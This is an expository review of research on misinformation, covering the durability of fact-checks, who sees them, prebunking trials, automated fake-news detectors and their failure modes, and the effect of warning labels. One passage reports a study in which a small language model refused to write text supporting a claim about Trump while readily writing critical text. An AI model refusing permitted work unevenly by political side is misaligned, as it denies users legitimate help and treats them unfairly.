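In April 2011, President Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate from Hawaii to answer the false claim that he was born abroad. Nyhan reports that more Americans then accepted that he was born in the United States, but that the share had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012. Few corrections come with such good evidence or so much publicity. Polls can't show whether people forgot about the certificate or listened to public figures who went on questioning it.

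*Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that followed 606 people in the United States, France and South Africa around the 2024 Paris Olympics. Before the Games, participants rated three true and three false posts, and after each rating they read a fact-check saying whether the post was true and why. About three weeks later, they rated the same posts again, along with six new ones.

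Participants rated false claims on a scale from 1 (very accurate) to 6 (very inaccurate). Claims they had seen corrected averaged 3.86 and claims they had not seen before averaged 3.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two of the six corrections did have a lasting effect, one about a supposed COVID-19 vaccine requirement (0.39 standard deviations) and one about a supposed ban on an energy drink (0.17).

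The experiment can't establish that the corrections' effect decayed almost completely, although the results look that way. Participants rated each claim before they read the fact-check and not again until three weeks later, so the experiment didn't measure how well the corrections worked at first. The corrections might also still have been helping after three weeks, but familiarity with the claims could have cancelled out the benefit.

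Familiarity may also partly explain the experiment's most striking result, the apparently large and lasting effect of fact-checks that confirmed true posts. The average rating of these posts improved from 3.13 to 2.20, while new true posts averaged 3.40. Contrary to what Wack and colleagues argue, the comparison with new posts doesn't rule out familiarity as the cause, because the new posts were unfamiliar as well as unchecked. Having seen a post before adds to the effect of confirming it if it is true, but works against correcting it if it is false.

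The fact-checks also slightly raised participants' estimates of how many of their fellow citizens would believe the corrected claims, to about 56 in 100, compared with 54 for new false claims. Participants may have reasoned that people only correct claims that many others believe.

Other corrections have had longer-lasting effects. In the experiments with 21 false claims such as the one about Marmite, belief still rose less often three weeks after a correction than without one. Nyhan also cites studies in which the benefit lasted for weeks. Experiments have not shown that one fact-check can remain effective for years against a false claim that people keep hearing.

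### Who reads the fact-check

A correction can only work if people see it. Nyhan describes a study in which he, Andrew Guess and Jason Reifler examined Americans' visits to untrustworthy news websites in the weeks before the 2016 election. Fewer than half of the people who visited one of these sites also visited a major fact-checking site. When fact-checkers had checked an article on one of the untrustworthy sites, only 3% of its readers also read the fact-check.

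Suppose 1,000 people read a false article and 400 believe it. If 3% of the believers read the fact-check, it reaches 12 of them. A correction that persuades half of those 12 leaves 394 people believing the article, and one that persuades them all leaves 388. Improving the wording of a fact-check can therefore achieve very little unless more believers see it. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) found that how writers arrange a correction makes little difference.

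The 3% figure probably underestimates how many readers learn that a story is false, since some will hear it on television or from a friend. It also comes from a single election ten years ago. But it is so low that even if many more readers had heard the correction elsewhere, most would still have missed it.

Selective exposure may account for part of the gap, because partisans have little reason to visit a site that keeps contradicting them. But readers who don't doubt a story also have no reason to look for a fact-check, whatever their politics. The audience for false stories is also concentrated. Untrustworthy sites supplied about 20% of the news read by the Americans with the most conservative news diets, and a tiny share of what everyone else read. Nyhan points out that readers in the first group are very interested in politics and may influence the people they talk to.

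Ordinary users could reach some believers by replying to false posts. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* tested short corrections from other users on 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. The corrections slightly reduced belief in false claims in Brazil and India, though often not significantly, and did even less in the United Kingdom. Such replies may reach more believers than a fact-checker's website does, but they seem to persuade fewer of the people who read them.

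### Politicians who repeat the claim

A newspaper usually publishes a fact-check once, while a politician can repeat the false claim at every rally. Nyhan considers this a major reason false beliefs last. People often judge a disputed claim by whether their own side's leaders endorse it, so a correction has to outweigh repeated messages from people they trust.

His example of the damage this can do is the "death panel" myth, which the former Alaska governor Sarah Palin popularized during the debate over Obama's health reforms. The reforms would have let Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pay for voluntary conversations with doctors about care at the end of life. The idea had drawn support from both parties, but lawmakers dropped it after the myth spread. The government later withdrew a regulation that would have done the same thing because it feared more controversy,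 and patients did not get the coverage until 2015.

Leaders' messages could also help explain why each party's supporters hold false or unsupported beliefs that suit them. In a March 2018 poll, 66% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans endorsed the unsupported claim that Russia had tampered with vote counts in 2016, while 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans accepted the intelligence agencies' conclusion that Russia had spread fake news to help Donald Trump. The poll doesn't show how much of these differences came from leaders' influence and how much from partisans' own wishes or prior beliefs.

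If Nyhan is right about leaders, discouraging politicians from making a false claim would do more good than correcting it afterwards. A fact-check that embarrassed a senator into dropping a claim could affect millions of people who never read the fact-check. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that corrections persuade readers, because researchers can't randomly assign which politicians tell the truth.

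### Accepting the fact and keeping the opinion

People who accept a correction may still hold the opinion that the false claim seemed to support. According to Nyhan, they often interpret the new fact in a way that suits their politics, for example by changing whom they blame for it. A voter who learns that unemployment has risen under her party's president can blame the previous president. Others accept a figure when asked about it but say they distrust its source. In these cases, confirmation bias affects how people interpret a fact they already accept.

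An opinion also often comes before the false belief that supports it. A voter may believe a false story about a politician because she already dislikes him, and she will probably still dislike him after learning that it was untrue. This would help explain why corrections did not lose Trump any votes in the experiment by Swire and colleagues.

Keeping the opinion isn't necessarily irrational, because people usually have more than one reason for it. Someone who wants longer prison sentences may believe that criminals deserve them, whether or not crime is rising. But in experiments that Nyhan cites, people who became more convinced that climate change is real also became more supportive of action against it. He concludes that the findings vary, and that nobody yet knows on which issues people will change their opinions when their factual beliefs change.

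### Warning people in advance

Corrections arrive late and fail to reach most believers, so some psychologists try to prepare people before they see a false story, which they call prebunking. The best-known method is inoculation, named by analogy with vaccination. It gives people a weak example of a manipulative technique and explains how to recognize it. This doesn't require checking a particular story first, and one short video can cover many stories that use the same trick.

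A British trial on Instagram seemed to show that this can work on a real platform. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) report showing a 19-second video advert to 375,597 users aged 18 to 34. The video warned about emotional manipulation, using the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. One to ten days later, users saw a poll with another invented headline and had to choose which of two techniques it used. In the treatment group, 60% correctly chose emotional manipulation, compared with 38% of a control group. In a second poll five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%.

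Some or all of this gap may have existed before anyone saw the video. Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign users to groups at random, so *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* used people born in April, July or October as controls. Birth month would have been a reasonable substitute for random assignment if the researchers had polled everyone else who received the advert, but they polled only those who had watched at least half of the video, about one in eight. These viewers were probably already more attentive to manipulation than the average user, and the control group was not selected in the same way.

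The treatment group also answered the poll more readily, in about 0.85% of poll views compared with 0.34% in the control group, but van der Linden and colleagues assume that this kind of self-selection affected both groups equally. An existing difference between the groups would also explain why the gap did not shrink over five months, even though the effects of inoculation often wear off. The second poll probably reached different people, so it can't show that anyone remembered the lesson.

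Even if the video caused the whole gap, the trial measured only whether people could name the technique in one headline, not whether they believed the headline, would share it, or could tell true stories from false ones. Recognizing emotional language may not help people tell true from false, because a true report of a dangerous epidemic may be frightening and an invented crime statistic may contain no emotional language. The control group also did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so something about the question or the other answer may have misled them.

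An earlier trial on YouTube, which did assign people at random, found a smaller improvement of about 5% to 10% in recognizing techniques. Evidence of longer-term effects is scarce. A 2023 meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, covered 42 studies with 42,530 people, but 35 of the studies measured the effect only immediately afterwards.

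People may also fail to use the skill when nothing reminds them of it. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports five experiments with an imitation feed. Inoculation against emotional manipulation reduced engagement with emotional posts only when every post in the feed was invented and relevant to that task. The effect disappeared when the researchers added real tweets, or invented ones that used other techniques such as personal attacks, and a real feed mixes all of these with unrelated posts.

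Prebunking is cheap, at $8.25 per thousand showings of the Instagram advert, and it may be useful for stories that no fact-checker has reached. Against a specific false claim, debunking is generally more effective than training people in advance, as Ecker and colleagues concluded in a 2024 paper quoted in Chan and Albarracín's reply. A video about frightening headlines, for example, gives viewers no reason to doubt the false claim that American troops found weapons in Iraq.

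## How do automated detectors work, and where do they fail?

An automated detector classifies a story by its wording, by evidence from other sources, or by the people who share it. Many detectors score above 90% in published tests, but often by recognizing a story's publisher or audience rather than checking whether it is true. They tend to do worse on new topics and unfamiliar outlets. Because most news is true, even a good detector can flag more true stories than false ones.

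### Classifying the text

The simplest detectors learn from articles already labelled "real" or "fake". Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, built one in the standard way. The program turned each article into a list of numbers, one for each term (a word or pair of neighbouring words). The number was higher if the term was common in that article but rare in others. During training, the program gave each term a weight, positive if it pointed towards fake news and negative if it pointed towards real news. To judge a new article, it multiplied each number by the term's weight, added up the results and called the article fake if the total passed a threshold.

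Verma used ISOT, a popular collection of about 45,000 articles, and the program classified 99.1% of the test articles correctly. But all of ISOT's real articles came from one news agency, Reuters, and its fake ones came from websites that fact-checkers had flagged, so a program can do well by recognizing Reuters' house style. Verma removed the agency's name before training, yet "said" and the names of weekdays still indicated real news, while "video" and "featured image" indicated fake news. A similar program still did well after Verma deleted the 1,000 most predictive words.

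Verma then tried the first program on 1,267 short political statements that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had already rated. It got 52% of them right, less than the 56% it would have got by calling every statement true. What the program had learned from the articles was almost useless for telling true statements from false ones, though the difference in length may explain part of the failure, since the articles averaged 415 words and the statements 18.

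### Checking a claim against evidence

Other systems check claims against evidence, since wording alone can't show whether something happened. They pick out a claim, search a database or the web for relevant documents, compare the documents with the claim and give a verdict. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, now usually does the comparing and often the searching.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact's archive. For each claim, a model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it did not have enough information. The researchers scored the answers using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (how often the model was right when it gave a certain rating) with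 recall (how many of the claims that deserved that rating got it).

Without help, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models designed to reason step by step did little better, and web search improved scores only moderately, even though PolitiFact's own articles were online. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's fact-checks, the best score rose to 0.90.

That jump is less impressive than it looks, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict. If the search found the right summary, the model only had to copy the answer. Looking up verdicts is still useful when a politician repeats a claim that somebody has already checked, but it won't help with a new one.

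The low scores may also make the models look worse than they were, because "Mostly True" is hard to tell from "Half True". DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when the only options were true and false. The 15 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

### Confirmation bias as a clue

A third group of detectors focuses on readers. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (Shu, Sliva and colleagues, 2017), an influential survey, names confirmation bias as one of two main reasons why people are vulnerable to fake news. The other is naive realism, the tendency to assume that one's own view is accurate and that people who disagree are uninformed, irrational or biased. The survey describes news as an exchange in which publishers want profit and a good reputation, while readers want true information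 and news that suits their opinions. Fake news thrives when publishers put short-term profit ahead of reputation and readers care more about having their opinions confirmed than about accuracy.

The survey also repeated the claim that corrections don't reduce false beliefs and can even strengthen them. Later research has mostly contradicted that claim. If it were true, catching false stories early would matter even more.

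*Beyond News Contents* (2017) used publishers' partisan bias and users' credibility as clues to whether a story was fake. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) listed confirmation bias and selective exposure among the theories that could guide the design of detectors.

Dou, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection*, turned the idea into a working system called UPFD. They reasoned that if people share fake news because it confirms their beliefs, then the beliefs of the people who share a story should help to show whether it is fake. The system works in four steps:

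1. It takes 200 recent tweets from each account that shared the story. A language model called BERT turns each tweet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the average of these lists stands for the user's preferences. BERT converts the story's text in the same way.
2. It draws a graph of how the story spread, with the story at the root and the users who shared it as branches. Twitter's data don't show where each user found the story, so the system guesses. It picks the most recent earlier sharer whom the user follows or, if there is none, the account with the most followers.
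3. A graph neural network, a program that updates each point in a graph using the points connected to it, mixes each user's numbers with those of their neighbours. The system then averages everything into a single description of the audience.
4. It joins this description to the numbers for the story's text, and a final classifier estimates the probability that the story is fake.

Dou and colleagues tested UPFD on 314 stories checked by PolitiFact and 5,464 celebrity stories checked by the site GossipCop. Half the stories in each collection were fake.

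| Detector | Accuracy on PolitiFact stories | Accuracy on GossipCop stories |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector using only the text | 76.5% | 85.8% |
| Best earlier detector using text and users | 83.2% | 96.4% |
| UPFD | 84.6% | 97.2% |

Information about users clearly helped, but UPFD was only 1.5 and 0.9 points more accurate than the best earlier system, which used people's profiles and comments instead of their past tweets.

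Confirmation bias may not explain these results. UPFD doesn't check whether a story agrees with the views of the people who shared it. It would work just as well if they had shared it out of habit or hostility, as long as fake and real stories had different audiences. Some of the accounts may also have been bots. *FakeNewsNet* (2018), which describes the dataset that Dou and colleagues used, reports that a bot detector classified almost 22% of the users involved with fake political news as bots, compared with about 9% for real news.

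The tweets are also an imperfect record of what people believed before they shared a story. Dou and colleagues collected each account's latest tweets, many of which were probably written after the story had spread. If an account no longer existed, they used tweets from other people who had shared the same story.

### Where results stand now

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation Structure-Semantic Transfer Learning for Robust Fake News Detection*, scored 93.2% on the PolitiFact stories and 97.7% on the GossipCop stories. Their system also connects stories that have users in common, with a stronger link for each shared user. They reran UPFD for comparison, and its best versions scored 85.8% and 96.0%. The original UPFD scores are not comparable because Dou and colleagues trained their system on 20% of the stories, while Chen and colleagues used 70%. Chen and colleagues therefore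 had only about 63 PolitiFact stories left for testing, so their system's 7.4-point lead there amounts to about five stories.

Chen and colleagues also tested their system on claims about COVID-19 after training it on one of these collections. It got 92.1% right after training on PolitiFact and 89.5% after training on GossipCop. These scores are weak evidence that the method works on new subjects. The COVID-19 collection contains 166 true claims and only 18 false ones, so a program that called every claim true would score about 90%.

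Detectors that use only the text still perform poorly on political stories. *Bridging Thoughts and Words* (2025) reports that several of them were 61% to 63% accurate on a PolitiFact collection and 84% to 85% accurate on a GossipCop one, though these were not the same balanced sets of stories.

The route a story takes from user to user seems to matter much less to detectors than who those users are. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, randomly rewired the connections in UPFD's two collections. The detectors still scored above 90% on GossipCop stories, and most scored well above 70% on PolitiFact ones. More than 75% of the nodes in these graphs are one step from the story, so detectors can learn little from the route. Dou and colleagues had similarly found that removing every connection between users in one version of UPFD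 lowered scores by only 4.0 points on PolitiFact stories and 1.6 on GossipCop ones.

Karn and Jensen also built a simple detector that ignored the connections. The scores in their text and table differ, putting it anywhere from 2 to 8 points behind the best graph-based detector. When they shuffled the information about users and stories instead of the connections, most detectors got much worse. Two still scored about 80% on GossipCop stories, perhaps because fake and real stories had different numbers of sharers.

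### A story's audience doesn't make it true

A detector like UPFD classifies a story by who shares it, without checking whether it is true. Suppose that 1,000 people who often share false claims about vaccines share an accurate report that a regulator has withdrawn a contaminated batch. The detector may flag the report because its audience resembles that of earlier fake stories. For the same reason, it could miss a false story that was popular with careful readers of reputable newspapers. These errors would not be spread evenly, because the detector would repeatedly flag true stories shared by some groups.

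*Prompt-and-Align* (2023) states the underlying assumption. It found that very active users tended to share either almost only real news or almost only fake news, and inferred that two stories with many readers in common are very likely either both true or both false. That may hold for the stories in a research collection, but ordinary sharing is more mixed. Even Twitter's supersharers of fake news linked far more often to other political news sources than to fake ones, so a detector that treated everything they shared as suspect would be wrong about most of it.

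Detectors can also mistake people who criticise false claims for people who believe them. According to *SMSD* (2026), earlier work labelled people as misinformation spreaders if more than half of their posts were about claims fact-checkers had found false. Someone who posts mostly to debunk such claims could get this label. *SMSD* separates users who support a false claim from those who question it.

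Detectors that use data on a story's audience also need people to share the story first, and by the time there is enough sharing to analyse, many people have already read it. *Sequential Classification of Misinformation* (2024) notes that UPFD and similar systems can run while a story is spreading, but that their designers did not build them for early detection.

### Simulating readers

*Ahead of the Spread* (2026) uses AI agents to simulate how a story would spread, so that a detector doesn't have to wait for real users to share it. This can only work if the simulated readers behave like real ones.

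*BELIEFSIM* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict which claims a particular person would believe, using judgments from two earlier studies with 318 and 409 participants. Without information about the person, the models predicted 56.8% of the judgments correctly in the first study and 88.9% in the second. Adding the person's demographic group and that group's typical beliefs, taken from the World Values Survey, raised these figures to 65.6% and 90.9%. Demographic details without the beliefs made predictions worse.

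The reported gains are probably too high, since Borah and colleagues tried seven kinds of belief and reported the one that worked best. They also grouped people by age, gender, education and where they lived, not by politics, so the experiment provides little evidence about partisan bias. The models may also stereotype people. When the researchers changed only the person's group, for example from rural to urban, the Llama and DeepSeek models changed their predictions much more often than the Mistral model.

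Krishna, Shirado and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information*, simulated whole networks in which true and false messages competed for the same people. They compared the results with online experiments in which participants had to work out whether a disaster was coming. In the simulations, false messages won when the first people to spread messages already held them. But the researchers mainly modelled optimism, a readiness to believe that there is no danger, and people may behave quite differently when a message is about an opposing political party.

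*Network Prebunking Problem* (2025) merges UPFD's sharing graphs into one large network, gives each user a susceptibility score, and uses the scores to choose whom to warn about misinformation in advance.

### When most stories are true

Suppose a platform runs a detector on 10,000 stories, of which 200 are false. The detector catches 90% of the false stories, which is 180, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 true ones, which is 490. Only 180 of the 670 flagged stories (27%) are false.

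This detector would be very good by human standards. Its *d′*, the measure of discernment from signal detection theory, would be about 2.9, compared with 1.19 for people in the American headline experiments. But because there are so many more true stories than false ones, it would have many more chances to flag a true story as false. The table shows the results when the same detector judges 10,000 stories with different proportions of false ones.

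| False stories among the 10,000 | False stories flagged | True stories flagged | Share of flagged stories that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,200 (12%) | 1,080 | 440 | 71% |
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 490 | 27% |

Researchers often test detectors on collections like the one in the first row. Real feeds are probably closer to the last row, since untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median American saw on Facebook in 2020. Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. With 200 false stories, the detector gets 94.9% of its verdicts right, but a program that called every story true would get 98% right without catching any of the false ones.

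Verma's program had this problem when tested on actual articles. On familiar topics, 46% of the test articles were fake, as were 99% of the articles it flagged. On new topics, only 12% of the test articles were fake, and the share of flagged articles that were fake fell to 70%. The share fell this far because fakes were rarer and the program also wrongly flagged about 5.5% of genuine articles, up from 0.6%. Either change alone would have left the share at about 94% or higher.

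Verma also trained a more powerful program, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), on the same articles, but it did not solve this problem. It was slightly better than the simple program on familiar topics and far worse on new ones, a failure that testing only on familiar topics would not have revealed. On new topics it flagged nearly every article, and only 15% of those it flagged were fake.

A detector that is right 27% of the time when it flags a story could still be useful to human fact-checkers, who would check 670 stories instead of 10,000 to find 180 of the 200 false ones. But it would be a poor basis for deleting stories automatically. Making the detector stricter would reduce the false alarms, but it would usually miss more false stories too.

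### New events, topics and outlets

Some detectors do well in tests because their training data covers the same events. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, examined collections of tweets about rumours. One included 80 tweets about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labelled "true", and 78 contained his name. If some of these tweets are in the training data and others are in the test data, a detector can learn to associate "Paul Walker" with "true". *It's about Time* (2023) found pairs of similar or identical posts in the training and test data of four such collections.

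Wu and Hooi then tested detectors only on events missing from the training data. In one collection, the best accuracy fell from 90.2% to 44.3%. There were four possible labels, so guessing would have given about 25%.

In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) ran a broader test on news articles from 2017 to 2022. They labelled each article reliable or unreliable based on its outlet's rating, then trained a detector and changed one thing at a time between training and testing. In the table, 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect classification.

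| What was new in the test | Score on familiar material | Score on new material |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Outlets | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The detector's scores were mediocre even on familiar material, and they fell most when it judged outlets from a side of politics it had not seen in training. COVID-19 did not lower the scores, which seems to conflict with Wu and Hooi's results. This is probably because the labels depended on the outlet, and outlets wrote about the pandemic in much the same style as they wrote about everything else. The detector may have learned the style of certain kinds of outlet. It probably did not just memorize individual outlets, because a similar program was poor at identifying which outlet had published an article.

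Verma found almost no loss in performance over time, but most of the articles came from only two years. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that results were similar for nearby years and much worse for distant ones.

Even after training on all kinds of outlets, their detector was less accurate on articles from right-leaning ones. Among articles from reliable outlets, it correctly classified about 79% of those from right-leaning outlets, compared with 86% from left-leaning outlets and 93% from centrist ones. It was also worse at catching articles from questionable right-leaning outlets. A conservative reader would therefore see more reliable news wrongly flagged and more unreliable news let through.

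### Who decides what is false?

A detector can be no better than the labels it learns from, and accurate labels take a lot of work. Fact-checkers can check individual claims, but an article may contain many true statements and one lie. Rating a whole outlet and giving all its articles the same label takes much less work. Speed is another reason to rate outlets. *Says Who?* (Kim and Dennis, 2018) argues that checking individual stories is too slow, because most people have read a story by the time the fact-check appears. But using outlet ratings as training labels marks every accurate article from an unreliable outlet as fake news.

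Applying one label to a whole event causes similar mistakes. Wu and Hooi describe a tweet that linked to an authentic Reuters photograph connected with Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. The tweet was labelled "false" because Snopes had debunked a fabricated image related to the same event. A detector that correctly classified the tweet as true would be scored as wrong.

Labels also depend on how misinformation is defined. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that some collections count satire and propaganda as misinformation, while others leave them out. A detector trained on one collection can therefore fail on another, even if nobody disputes the facts.

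Ordinary people are a cheaper source of labels. Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, collected thousands of judgments from non-experts and found that they often agreed with those of experts, but warns that cognitive biases can get into the data used to train fact-checking systems. Given the partisan bias found in headline experiments, a crowd made up mostly of one party's supporters would probably label too many of the other party's true stories false. Collecting more labels from the same crowd would not correct this, but using a politically balanced crowd might, since the two sides' errors would partly cancel out.

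### Political lean in language-model verdicts

Language models can treat political claims unevenly without giving biased verdicts. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) studied a fact-checking system that used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model sometimes refused to write a passage supporting a claim about Trump, but it readily wrote critical passages about subjects it refused to support. The system also retrieved quite different documents depending on how the researchers framed the task. Yet its final verdicts stayed fairly stable, possibly because the documents were similar enough in meaning to support the same conclusion.

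DeVerna and colleagues found that language models with web search cited sources with a strong liberal lean. They measured an outlet's lean by whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more on Twitter. A neutral, accurate website would count as liberal if mostly Democrats shared it, so the finding doesn't show that the sources were slanted or the verdicts wrong. Still, a conservative who looks at the citations may see few sources she trusts.

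Accuracy also varies by subject. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on fake news written with the help of AI. Both did better on stories about AI and technology than on stories about COVID-19 and public health. GPT-5.1 was also relatively weak on local news, and Gemini 3 Flash on politics. This is likely because the models' training data contained more about technology than about local affairs. If so, detectors may be least reliable on local stories, which few other people will check.

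### Breaking news and missing facts

Evidence-based detectors can fail on a new story because there may be no evidence about it yet. Shu and colleagues warned in 2017 that fake news often concerns events too recent for existing databases to cover. Faster search only partly solves the problem, because in the first hours after an explosion, the web may contain little about it except the rumours that a detector is supposed to check.

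A search can also turn up evidence from the wrong time. An article from 2019 may confirm that a bridge was closed, while the story being checked says it closed this morning. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) presents a detector that uses dates when selecting evidence. The researchers tested it on three collections, each time leaving that collection out of the training data. It did best on two and slightly worse than another detector on the third. MUSER, an evidence-based system that doesn't explicitly match dates, did poorly on all three.

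People who write fake news can also change its wording or presentation to get past a detector.

The hardest stories to detect may contain no false statements. A report could say that burglaries in a town rose by 20% last month and leave out that they had fallen by half over the year. Shu and colleagues noted that fake news may use true evidence in the wrong context to support a false claim. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) describes a detector that combines signs that a story has left something out with the usual signs of falsehood. To do this well, a detector needs a standard for what a fair report should include, and partisans often disagree about that even when they accept the same facts.

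## What happens when a label or an AI tells readers that a story is false?

A clear label saying that a story is false usually makes people believe it less, even when the story suits their politics. Vague labels have much less effect, and wrong ones can make readers doubt true stories. Verdicts from recent AI chatbots also change what people think, whether the verdicts are right or wrong.

### A flag that made people think but not doubt

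In late 2016, Facebook began flagging some stories as disputed by third-party fact-checkers. *Fake News on Social Media* (Moravec, Minas and Dennis, 2019) tested this flag on 83 undergraduates from a business course. Each student read 50 headlines about American politics, laid out like Facebook posts. The researchers chose 40 that could plausibly be true or false and put the flag on a random 20 of them. The students rated each headline's credibility on a seven-point scale.

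Students rated headlines that suited their politics 0.18 points higher for credibility than other headlines. The flag had no detectable effect on credibility, whether or not the headline suited the student. But students did notice the flag, spending 1.4 seconds longer on flagged headlines, and another 1.9 seconds if the headline also suited their politics.

The students wore headsets that recorded the brain's electrical activity using electroencephalography (EEG). Alpha waves, one of the brain's rhythms, weaken in a region that becomes more active. By this measure, the front of the brain was more active when a headline fit the student's beliefs but carried a flag. Moravec and colleagues think the conflict made students uncomfortable and led them to think harder, but not hard enough to overcome their existing beliefs.

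They also concluded that people ignore headlines that challenge their opinions, because an analysis added after the main one found less brain activity for such headlines. However, students did not spend significantly less time on these headlines, and the estimate was that they spent slightly more. Edwards and Smith had earlier found that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with. Brain regions also have many functions, so lower activity is weak evidence that someone ignored a headline.

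The size of the bias is also easy to exaggerate. *'Fake News' Can't Be Flagged Down*, an article from Moravec's business school, Texas McCombs, reports that students "overwhelmingly" believed headlines that suited them, but the difference was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

More seriously, the researchers placed flags at random on true and false headlines, so the flags did not indicate accuracy. A student who saw one on a story she knew to be true had good reason to ignore the rest. The experiment is better evidence about how readers respond to a vague and unreliable flag than about how they respond to correct verdicts.

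### Labels that reduced belief

Experiments that labeled only false stories have had better results. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Some participants saw warnings on most of the false posts and others saw none. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who distrusted fact-checkers most, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

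MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) lists several of the researchers' possible explanations for why people respond to fact-checkers they distrust. People may trust fact-checkers' skill but think they pick their targets unfairly. They may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly to show loyalty to their party, or they may worry about looking foolish if they share a flagged story. A warning may also prompt them to reread a headline and notice its faults themselves. The experiments did not establish which of these explanations is right.

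In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested Facebook's "disputed" flag on 5,271 Americans, putting it only on false headlines. The flag lowered readers' ratings of how accurate those headlines were by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was about twice as large for headlines that suited the reader's politics as for those that did not. If people mainly resisted unwelcome corrections, one would expect the opposite.

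In a second experiment, with 1,568 people who shared political content online, the researchers stamped "FALSE" in red across the picture.

| False headlines | Would consider sharing, no labels | Would consider sharing, stamped "FALSE" |
|---|---|---|
| Suited the reader's politics | 33.7% | 16.7% |
| Did not suit | 26.0% | 14.7% |

Readers were initially more willing to share stories that suited them, which left more room for a drop and probably explains part of the difference. In relative terms, the "FALSE" stamp cut sharing by about half for those stories and by 43% for the others. One reader in six would still consider sharing a story that suited them after seeing the stamp.

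These results are compatible with those of Moravec and colleagues. The 0.03 effect of the "disputed" flag equals about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and a study of 83 students could easily miss an effect that small. The flag's wording also matters. "Disputed" may suggest that the evidence is mixed, and an earlier experiment by Clayton and colleagues found that "rated false" worked better. *Appealing to Sense and Sensibility*, a later paper by two of the EEG study's three researchers, tested more forceful flags and found that they reduced belief.

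### When readers have already made up their minds

Labels may do very little to reduce belief in a claim that people have heard constantly from a politician they support. In *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, Blanchar and Norris (2024) showed 1,078 Americans four posts in which Donald Trump falsely alleged fraud in the 2020 election. Half of them saw the posts with Twitter's "disputed" tags. The tags did not reduce belief among the 290 Trump voters.

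Trump voters who knew a lot about politics believed the posts more with the tags than without them, by about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Trump voters who had doubted the fraud claims beforehand also believed the posts more with the tags, and that difference was significant. Blanchar and Norris had not predicted that the tags would backfire, and they urge caution because the subgroups were small. They are more confident that the tags became less effective as Trump voters' political knowledge increased.

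This need not be motivated reasoning. A reader who has followed a dispute for weeks learns almost nothing from a tag saying that the claim is disputed, but she would learn more from a tag on an unfamiliar story. She may also already have a firm opinion about Twitter.

### What readers infer from a missing label

Fact-checkers can't label every false story, and readers may take the lack of a label to mean that a story has passed a check. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect. In their first experiment, half the false headlines carried a "disputed" flag. Unflagged headlines, both true and false, got accuracy ratings 0.011 higher than the same headlines did when no flags were shown. This increase was about a third the size of the effect on flagged headlines. Of the participants asked what a missing flag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

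The effect was larger with the bold red stamp. Willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose from 29.8% when no headlines had labels to 36.2% when other false headlines had stamps.

Bayes' rule predicts this. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all headlines are true and that fact-checkers never make mistakes. If they check 75% of headlines and label the false ones, only a quarter of the false headlines remain unlabelled. The probability that an unlabelled headline is true is then:

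0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.80

If fact-checkers check only 5% of headlines, the same calculation gives 0.51, so a missing label should hardly change her mind. Pennycook and colleagues told participants in the second experiment that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines, which probably made the effect larger than it would be on a real platform. The effect could still be large on a platform where readers wrongly believe that fact-checkers check nearly everything.

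The researchers also tried stamping "TRUE" on most of the true headlines and "FALSE" on most of the false ones, so that a headline without a stamp was clearly unchecked. This slightly reversed the implied truth effect. An automated detector could label far more stories than human fact-checkers can, but it would also put "TRUE" on some false ones.

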